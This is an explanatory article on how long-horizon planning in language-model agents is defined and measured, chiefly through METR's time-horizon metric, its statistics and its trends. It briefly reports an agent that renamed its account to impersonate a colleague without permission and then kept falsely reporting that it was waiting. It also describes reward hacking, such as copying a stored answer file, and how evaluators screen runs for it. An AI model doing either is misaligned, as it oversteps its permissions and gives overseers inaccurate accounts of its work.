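# Long-horizon planning in language-model agents: how it is measured and why it matters for safety

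## What makes a task long for an AI agent

Long-horizon planning is the ability to choose, carry out and correct a long series of actions toward a goal, where later actions depend on the results of earlier ones. AI researchers now use the term mostly for language-model agents, which are systems built on a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that do jobs such as repairing software or analysing data with little human help. The length of job an agent can finish limits how much work people can hand over to it. It also matters for safety, because an agent that runs longer unsupervised can do more harm before anyone notices.

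A task's length differs from its difficulty in the ordinary sense. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single one. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), Rein, a METR researcher, similarly said that models answer mathematics olympiad questions that very few people can answer, but still fail at errands not much harder than booking a flight.

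### An agent at work

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers give it tools and run it in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, and the model reads the result as new text before writing the next command. The software that supplies the tools, memory and loop is called the scaffold, or in many papers the harness.

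Suppose a small company asks an agent to fix an invoicing program that crashes whenever it prints the monthly report. The agent runs the program and gets an error about a date in an unexpected format, so it rewrites the code that reads dates. On the next run, the program gets further but stops at a customer who pays in another currency. The agent fixes that too, and the report prints, but the totals appear next to the wrong names because the new date code sorts the customers in a different order.

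A step is one command and the response it gets. A run is the whole attempt, from the request until the agent stops or uses up its allowance. Before a command, the model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought (for example, "The totals look right but sit one row too low, so the order must have changed").

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A debugging run fills the window quickly with error messages and file contents, and the scaffold then has to summarise the older material or drop it. If the note about the date code is lost, the agent no longer knows why the totals are misplaced. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses the term "task state" for everything an agent has to keep track of: the requirements, the actions completed, the files produced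 and the facts discovered so far.

Researchers do not quite agree on whether an agent includes its scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "agent" to mean the model and the way developers prompt it, while other papers use it to mean the model and scaffold together. The wider usage has a practical advantage, because nobody can test a model on a long task without a scaffold. The survey also reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks with a better scaffold, so any figure for the length of task an agent can manage applies to that model and scaffold together.

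### What "long" can mean

METR measures a task's length by its human completion time, which does not directly measure anything about the agent. If a skilled engineer who had never seen the invoicing program would need two hours to get it working, the task's human completion time is two hours. METR's reference people are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity who start each task without having seen it before, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends reading "two hours" as what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in that time. The company's own programmer, who wrote the invoicing code, might need only twenty minutes.

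METR uses these times to derive an agent's time horizon, which is the human completion time at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), described it as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours, though people often read it that way. An agent with that horizon might finish the invoicing job in fifteen minutes, or fail at it in five.

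Elapsed time is a separate measure. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write working code in one go and have less to look up. METR does not publish exact agent times because they vary considerably with the setup and the company serving the model. Elapsed time can also increase for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, such as when an agent takes only two steps, starting an eight-hour computation and reading the result.

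A step count is less objective than it looks, and it is meaningful only alongside a description of the tools. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions needed to get from the starting state to completion, and they treat it as a property of the task, whoever attempts it. That is only partly right, because the count also depends on the tools and on who does the work. If the scaffold offers a command that runs all of the invoicing program's tests at once, the job might take twenty steps. If the agent has to run each test separately, it might take sixty, even though there is nothing more to figure out. The same job also takes a human more actions than it takes a model that writes the new date code in a single action.

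Some evaluators count tokens instead. *SkillHorizon* (2026) builds chains of office work in seven simulated business environments and sorts them by the number of tokens exchanged in a successful reference solution, from 64,000 to a million. Over that range, the average share of intermediate goals that five language models reached fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. Tokens are easy to count and show how much a task strains the context window, but a task that uses many tokens may still be simple. For example, searching an enormous log file for one date can involve reading a lot of text but making almost no decisions.

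Chen and colleagues distinguish the length of a task from the length of a model's context window. The window is the number of tokens the model can attend to, while long-term memory, their term for whether information survives from one step or session to the next, depends on the whole system. A scaffold can get a model with a short window through a long task by summarising as it goes, at some risk of losing an important detail. A system with a huge window can still start every session with nothing retained from the last.

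The invoicing job differs from a series of small chores because its decisions depend on one another. The agent cannot see the currency fault until it has fixed the date fault, and it cannot make sense of the misplaced totals without remembering how it changed the dates. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on this kind of dependence. It defines a task as long-horizon if success depends on the agent tracking the current state, respecting dependencies between actions, or recovering from mistakes over many interactions with its environment.

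One recorded run illustrates the problem with simpler counts. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming the account and messaging the wrong colleague, changed anything outside the agent, and those two explain the whole failure. Wang and colleagues' definition fits this case well, but it doesn't produce a number. Somebody has to read the run and judge which decisions depend on others, and that is presumably why evaluators so often use hours, steps and tokens instead.

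Goal horizon is separate from task length. It is how far in the future the outcomes a system acts to bring about are. The invoicing agent's goal is to produce a correct report this afternoon. A program that takes one second to decide how to invest a pension fund may be choosing investments for the fund's value in thirty years, so its task is short but its goal horizon is long. An agent that spends a week translating an encyclopedia has a long task, but its goal ends with the last entry. Some arguments about dangerous AI depend on goal horizon, so measurements of task length do not settle them.

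### Making a plan, carrying it out, changing it

An agent can fail at the invoicing job by choosing a bad approach, such as rewriting the whole program. It can also choose a sensible approach but carry it out badly, such as by editing the wrong file. Or it can plan and execute well up to the third fault, then fail to see that its own first repair caused it. Planning, execution and revision are separate abilities, and a success rate alone does not distinguish between them.

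The 2025 paper *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes an experiment that tests execution separately from planning. The experimenters give the model a dictionary that pairs words with values. At each turn they name one or more of the words, and the model has to look up their values and add them to a running total. The experimenters decide what to look up and how to combine it, so if the total goes wrong at the fiftieth turn, the error can't come from the model's planning.

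*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) had models announce one of four planning styles (predefined, sequential, hierarchical or search), then compared their success when software enforced that style with their success when they wrote a plan and proceeded more freely. Enforcement raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. A good part of the failure on the household tasks therefore came from not following the plan. Enforcement helped much less on the software tasks, where more than half of attempts still failed even with the declared style enforced.

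How far ahead an agent plans is also independent of how long its task is. *Coarse-to-Control* (2026), a study of robot control, kept the test tasks the same and changed only how far ahead the model had to outline its actions before it moved. Having the model make a long plan instead of none raised average success from 96.45% to 97.90%, a small gain on tasks the robot could nearly always do anyway. The invoicing job is an example of a long task that doesn't need a long plan. Nobody can know about the misplaced totals at the outset, because the fault does not exist yet. A detailed twenty-step plan would be useless by the fourth step, so the agent does better to look one or two moves ahead and revise often. Finishing a task that takes a person two hours is therefore weak evidence that an agent can foresee anything two hours ahead.

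### Hard cases

METR counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its test is whether someone could easily split the work among many people, or many copies of a model, working in parallel. A thousand mathematicians could solve the problems in an hour without communicating, but a thousand programmers could not finish the invoicing job in seven seconds, because each would need to know what the others had just changed.

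METR applies the same test to a search for needles in a haystack of ten million words. One person would need weeks to read that much, but the text can easily be split into pieces and searched separately, so the task is not long in the relevant sense. It would count as long if each needle contained directions to the next, as when a historian follows a name from one archive to another, even if the amount of text stayed the same.

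Counting steps alone gives the opposite answer on the thousand problems, and published studies also differ on what counts as long. The running total in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* appears to be a job that many people could share, with each adding up a portion and someone combining the results. By METR's test it would probably not qualify as long. It becomes sequential because the experimenters give the model the words one turn at a time. The experiment still tests whether a model stays accurate over many turns, but its results and METR's concern different kinds of length, so they need not agree even though both are called "long-horizon".

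Two tasks can take people about the same time even when one seems harder. Filan pointed out to Rein that people who know how to multiply 67 by 34 by hand need a couple of minutes, and that those who know how to solve a simple differential equation may need about as long, though the equation seems harder in some sense. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. When everyone timed on a task has the background for it, their time may track something closer to the number of actions required, which he admitted is a vague quantity that would be harder to estimate directly. This doesn't fully remove the effect of expertise. One of METR's longest tasks, which Rein called more expertise-heavy than action-heavy, asks for two inputs that produce the same output from an altered version of MD5, an old algorithm for computing digital fingerprints. Such a task could be shorter for a model that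 has learned the published attacks on MD5 than its human time suggests.

A short task can also become long because the agent keeps failing. Wang and colleagues distinguish the required horizon from the realised one, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If the invoicing agent misunderstands the currency fault, it may try one wrong repair after another, each with its own error messages. The record of the run then looks like that of a long task, even though the task could have been done in far fewer steps.

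An agent's run can also be shorter than the task required. As the *SkillHorizon* tasks got longer, the models more often submitted unsuccessful final answers with much of the work undone and tool calls still available. Unproductive steps make some failed runs long, while stopping early makes others short, so a plot of success against the length of the agent's own runs could slope up, down or not at all. Setting task length beforehand, from human completion times or a successful reference solution, avoids this problem.

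### Why one measure is not enough

Even when a task's length is fixed beforehand, it predicts an agent's success rather poorly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) sorted the company's own research tasks by the hours of human work they would take. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success varied more by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. This comparison is rough, because the kinds of work may also differ in typical length and all the figures are one company's internal estimates.

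Part of the reason may be that jobs that take a human the same amount of time differ greatly in how much their steps depend on one another. Watching a training run can take hours but require few decisions, most of them independent. Code that serves a model to users has parts that must work together, and a mistake in one may show up only in another.

The choice of measure also depends on who will use it. A manager deciding what to delegate wants to know how many hours the task would take a person. An engineer designing an agent's memory needs to know how many tokens a job generates and how far back the agent must reach for a fact. Someone who has to catch mistakes while the agent is running needs to know the elapsed time, which determines how long they have to react, and how many changes the agent makes to systems outside itself. The agent that went looking for Alex Turner had renamed an account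 without permission, but its 98 actions would have looked like ordinary office work to anyone tracking only steps, tokens or minutes.

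## How the time horizon is calculated

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. They adapted it from item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. METR's main change was to set a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. The calculation then only has to estimate the agent's ability, which is expressed in minutes instead of abstract points.

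### Tasks that software can score

METR uses self-contained tasks that a program can grade. To include the invoicing job from the previous section, METR would have to save a copy of the faulty program, write instructions that someone unfamiliar with the job could follow, and write a script that compares the printed report with a correct one. The original suite contained 170 tasks from three collections.

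| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four files |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Convert data to a new format after working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Make a model-training script run faster without changing what it does |

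METR wrote the SWAA questions because the other tasks take about a minute or more, which is too long for early models. GPT-3, from 2020, failed everything above that length. The staff wrote the questions before running any model on them, to avoid favouring or penalising particular models, and then dropped the few that more than one person got wrong.

Every attempt has to count as a pass or a fail. METR sets a pass mark at human level for tasks that are scored on a scale, such as how fast a program runs. On RE-Bench, the mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, and an agent that gets most of the way to that score receives no credit. When METR gave partial credit instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. METR thinks the higher figure overstates the model's ability, because averaging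 half marks on a hard task is easier than matching a person half the time.

### Timing the people

METR times human contractors on the tasks, a step it calls baselining. They work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to catch cheating. The contractors earn bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. METR uses only successful attempts to calculate a task's length.

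METR combines the times from successful human attempts using the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If three people need one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and twenty minutes. One very slow attempt therefore raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. METR also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average does.

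Discarding the failures probably makes some tasks look shorter than they are. In the original study, 286 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded and well over a hundred failed. If slow people tend to give up, the estimated length comes mostly from the fast ones. METR's pay scheme made this more likely, because a stuck contractor could expect to earn more by quitting and starting another task. When METR counted the failures and applied its own formula to the contractors, they had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours on each task. METR regards that figure as artificially low and not directly comparable with an agent's horizon.

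The measured times also include some overhead. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to fifteen minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On a three-second question, that overhead would take much longer than answering, so METR employees did the SWAA questions in a custom web application that stops timing as soon as they choose an answer.

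METR gives every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours, because that is how long people had to get the best score they could. They could use AI tools, which may have raised the score that agents must reach to pass. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to other tasks, but it defines a task's length as the time a median AI researcher would need without AI help, and it uses language models to estimate that time. A two-hour horizon therefore means something different in each source.

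### Running the agent

Once the tasks have lengths, METR connects the model to a scaffold and tries the resulting agent on a small practice set. At this stage, staff choose the scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent on the main set, six times per task (the original study used about eight), with a limit on tokens and time. A full evaluation takes about a thousand runs and typically at least one to two weeks.

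The 50% is an average across tasks, though people often misread it as the agent's chance of success on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In repeated runs on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent given a task at its horizon may therefore often be nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail, and the user can't tell which from the task's length.

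Before calculating the time horizon, METR checks the runs for reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The invoicing agent could do this by finding the file that holds the correct report and copying it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff checks to find suspicious runs, and then several human reviewers examine them and decide whether to change the scores. If an agent cheats often, its horizon can change a lot depending on whether those runs count as passes or failures.

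### Fitting the curve

For each agent, METR now has a list of tasks, each with a human completion time and a share of runs that passed. It fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to these results:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is the time a human takes to complete it, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into one half. When t equals h, the expression in the brackets is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50%.

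Logarithms to base 2 count doublings, so the formula assumes that going from ten minutes to twenty increases difficulty as much as going from four hours to eight. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for agents barely rises between two and thirty minutes.

METR fits h and β separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It also gives similar tasks less weight, since an agent that can fill in a three-by-three crossword has a good chance with a five-by-five one. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of sixteen tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

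Small changes in this step can alter the published numbers. Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake and reports that fixing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### From 50% to 80% and 99%

The curve gives a horizon for any success rate. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. These two points determine the curve's slope.

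For a success rate of 80%, the expression inside σ must equal the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, which is about 1.39. The base-2 logarithms of 289 and 27 are about 8.17 and 4.75, so the two horizons are 3.42 doublings apart. Dividing 1.39 by 3.42 gives β ≈ 0.4.

A slope of 0.4 means that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by about a third each time a task doubles in length. Opus 4.5's odds are four to one at 27 minutes and even after 3.42 doublings. For a two-hour task like the invoicing job, the curve gives Opus 4.5 a 63% chance of success.

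The horizon at success rate p is h / 2^(ln(p/(1 − p))/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. For a 99% success rate, ln(0.99/0.01) is about 4.6, and dividing by the slope gives 11.3. Halving 289 minutes 11.3 times leaves about seven seconds.

| Success rate | Horizon on the Opus 4.5 curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

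METR's own account of the formula uses natural logarithms, which makes the slope about 0.58 instead of 0.4. The horizons come out the same.

### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

The seven-second figure follows from the curve's shape, not from a measurement by METR, and there are good reasons to doubt it. To measure a 99% horizon directly, evaluators would need many tasks of about the right length that the agent passes 99 times in 100. METR points out that these tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. Faulty tasks are another problem, because if an agent truly fails one task in a hundred, a single wrong answer key in a set of a hundred would roughly double its apparent failure rate.

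The logistic curve also fits performance on easy tasks poorly. It predicts almost certain success when tasks are short enough, but agents occasionally fail even very easy ones. Because a steep curve gives such failures a very low probability, including them in the fit makes the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

METR tested how much this matters using Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It edited the results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the edited results were strictly better than the real ones, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. By the conversion above, the same edit would raise the implied 99% horizon from about twenty seconds to about four minutes. Because a few failures on trivial tasks can change the 99% horizon this much,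 it isn't much use for deciding whether to rely on an agent.

An agent may have no 99% time horizon. If it fails 2% of even the easiest tasks, its success rate won't reach 99% at any task length.

METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%, because those two have grown at similar rates. That seems a reasonable guess about the trend, but it doesn't establish how long the horizons at high success rates are now. The 80% horizon also calls for some caution, because the slopes fitted separately to each agent seem to be quite noisy. When METR tested different curves by predicting results on task families it had left out, the curve with one slope shared by all agents predicted best. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore have different 80% horizons partly by chance.

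### Which tasks go in

METR revised its suite in January 2026, adding 73 HCAST tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, for a total of 228. Most removals and updates dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that agents could easily exploit. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The models had not changed, and METR attributes the shifts mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. It also acknowledges that it has no rigid rule for selecting tasks and that the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

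A few tasks can greatly change the measured horizon of the strongest agents. About 15% of the tasks are public, and in its March analysis METR recalculated the horizons without them in case models had seen the answers. For most models the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks still in the 228-task suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at tasks that involve optimising something.

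The suite also needs tasks that agents fail. If an agent passes nearly everything, the results show that its horizon is long but put no firm upper limit on it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that METR published in November 2026, adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of these tasks is to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers score the results themselves. This lets METR test work that a script can't score, but the scores depend on the researchers' judgment.

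### Tasks that nobody has timed

When no contractor completes a task, or METR doesn't ask anyone to try, a researcher estimates how long it would take a human. The original suite had 21 such tasks, all from HCAST. Measured times are scarcer for the longest tasks, which matter most for strong agents. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 suite that take eight hours or more.

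An experiment in the original study shows how unreliable time estimates can be. Contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four software faults in SWE-bench Verified that annotators had judged to take less than 15 minutes. The annotators had assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, which may explain much of the gap.

Measured times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task labelled "eight hours" could therefore be a two-hour task.

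These errors make the longest labels in the suite too high on average, because a task can get one of those labels either by being long or by being overestimated. An agent that passes those tasks is therefore credited with completing longer tasks than it did. METR tried capping task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. It also added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was 25% to 40% lower than measured. METR puts little weight on the exact figure, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

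### Scaffold and token budget

In its January 2026 revision, METR also moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The move changed the scaffold and prompts as well as the software that runs the tasks, so METR ran several models on both systems. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Original suite, Vivaria | Original suite, Inspect | 2026 suite, Vivaria | 2026 suite, Inspect |
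|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | not run |

On the original suite, GPT-4o and o3 scored higher under Vivaria by a margin that chance does not easily explain. METR found no statistically significant difference for the other three models. Even the 42-minute gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be due to chance. On the 2026 suite, each of the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizon on both systems.

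This is reassuring about the switch, but it doesn't show much about how far a better scaffold could extend an agent's horizon, because METR compared two general-purpose setups of its own. In the original study, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting its setup to o1, an OpenAI model, and a similar amount of time on the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models got the same scaffolding with minor changes at most. METR described its results as a reasonable lower bound and said that some models might be capable of more.

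The token limit has a similar effect. An agent that runs out of tokens fails however well it was doing, so a tight limit shortens the measured horizon. METR checks for this after the runs. In the original study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what it would have cost to pay an engineer for the same task. Evaluators could have spent several times more on each run and still paid less than they would have paid an engineer, though it is unclear how much further the agents would have got.

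### Confidence intervals

METR estimates the uncertainty in a time horizon with a hierarchical bootstrap. It samples task families from the suite at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs of each task, then fits the curve again. The original study repeated this 10,000 times. The spread of the resulting horizons shows how much the estimate might have differed with other tasks and runs.

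The intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the original suite gave a range of 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 2 to 21 hours). The 2026 suite, which has more than twice as many long tasks, narrowed this to 170 to 729 minutes (about 3 to 12 hours). Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the range for Opus 4.6 was five to 66 hours, even though no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

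These ranges leave out several sources of error because the bootstrap keeps the human times, the type of curve and the scaffold fixed. METR found that other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of its alternative calculations still fell inside the published intervals. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

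Much of this error affects all agents in the same direction. If the two-hour tasks in a suite happen to be easy for language models, every agent's horizon comes out too long. METR is therefore more confident about how fast horizons are growing than about the horizon of any particular model.

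## What the time-horizon measurements show

METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon rose from three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is about a ninetyfold increase in 32 months. The table lists some of the leading models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
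| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
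| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit |

The estimates down to Claude Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, when METR recalculated part of its series on the enlarged suite, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. They predate the software correction of March 2026, so the most recent ones are somewhat too high. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time-horizon estimate, and it warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models.

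Neighbouring intervals overlap, sometimes almost entirely. The estimates for o3 and Claude Opus 4 are 20 minutes apart, so we can't tell from the table which of the two was better. The larger change from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much clearer, since GPT-4o's interval ends at ten minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's begins at 32.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The doubling time depends on the year the line starts from and the task suite METR uses.

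| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite | Growth per year, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models in its original series. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold, so the 196-day figure for the January suite still uses their original results.

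On both suites, growth looks faster the later the trend line starts, because a line that starts in 2023 averages a slow period with a fast one. GPT-4o could manage tasks of about five minutes, only half a doubling beyond what GPT-4 had managed 14 months earlier. Over the next 18 months, the horizon doubled six times, or about once every three months, to reach Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

This looks more like a change of pace around 2024 than one steady exponential since 2019. METR saw a hint of this too, since the points for the whole period lie slightly further from a straight line on the new suite than on the old one. The 89-day figure is the least certain of the three because it covers less than two years of releases and METR published no interval for it.

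METR still describes the trend as exponential. Its original study found that an exponential curve fit the data much better than a linear one, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes every year, or a hyperbolic one, in which growth keeps accelerating until the horizon becomes infinite on some date. But that comparison only included models released up to March 2025, so it left out much of the period of faster growth.

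METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would rise and then level off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that the rising half of such a curve looks just like an exponential. When the curve is fitted to that half alone, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The measurements therefore can't rule out a ceiling on the horizon or give a useful estimate of where one might be.

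Part of the faster growth on the January suite came from the new tasks. About four doublings separate the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from GPT-5 on the original suite, compared with nearly six on the January suite, because the older model scored lower on the January suite and the newer one scored higher. The models were released 21 months apart, so growth between them appears almost 50% faster on the January suite.

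METR's new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 lies inside the interval it had given for the old one. This is only limited reassurance, as METR acknowledges, because the interval describes how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks. Changing only part of the suite shortened the doubling time by a fifth, so a wholly different set of software tasks could plausibly change it by more. Errors in the human completion times seem to matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of those times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%.

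### How the suite reached its ceiling

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to measure the original time horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as agents improved.

The January suite raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR said at the time that the suite still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

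When an agent fails too few tasks, evaluators have to extend the fitted curve beyond the data, and the time-horizon estimate depends heavily on the slope they assume.

Suppose an agent passes 70% of the eight-hour tasks in a suite that contains almost nothing longer. With a slope of 0.4, the value calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 35 hours. It would be about 21 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 57 hours with a slope of 0.3. All three curves fit the agent's results on the eight-hour tasks.

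On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its time-horizon chart. The model's horizon was at least 16 hours. METR also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a stronger model tested on the same tasks could get much the same result.

The result caused some alarm online, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, replied that the ceiling exists only at a 50% success rate. If the required rate is 80%, there are still plenty of tasks that the model can't do reliably, and at 95% there are more. Marcus sees unreliability as the main weakness of language models, and a chart that requires success only half the time barely measures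 it.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. METR's suite has many tasks of around that length, so Naam is right that the 80% figure stays within the range of the tasks. METR could therefore keep ranking models by their 80% horizons after the 50% figures had become unreliable. But the 80% horizon is more sensitive than the 50% horizon to the choice of curve and to a few odd failures on easy tasks.

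The 80% horizon of four hours also shows that the 50% horizon could be well above 16 hours. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, it would be two doublings above the 80% horizon, which requires a slope of about 0.7. That is much steeper than the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. With Opus 4.5's slope, the 50% horizon would be about 43 hours. Both values are compatible with "at least 16 hours".

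Agents have also done work outside the suite that seems too long for their measured horizons. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR staff member describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run), and adapted a giant game to run on another system. Each project would take one person many weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons would have suggested.

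These are unusually favourable cases. Each job came with a very clear specification, and people hear more about successful projects than failed ones. A C compiler is also easy to test, since an agent can compile thousands of existing programs and see which ones break. The examples suggest that agents can complete tasks far longer than their time horizon when they get constant, reliable feedback. The same writer doubted that METR could build enough new software tasks of a similar kind to measure the best agents through the end of 2026.

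Marcus separately questions what caused the growth. He attributes much of the recent progress to the software around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results, and not to larger models. METR's measurements can't separate the two causes, because each horizon is for a model and its scaffold together, and the scaffolds METR chooses from include the companies' own products, Claude Code and Codex. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone who expects larger models alone to continue the trend, though it hardly matters for judging what agents can do.

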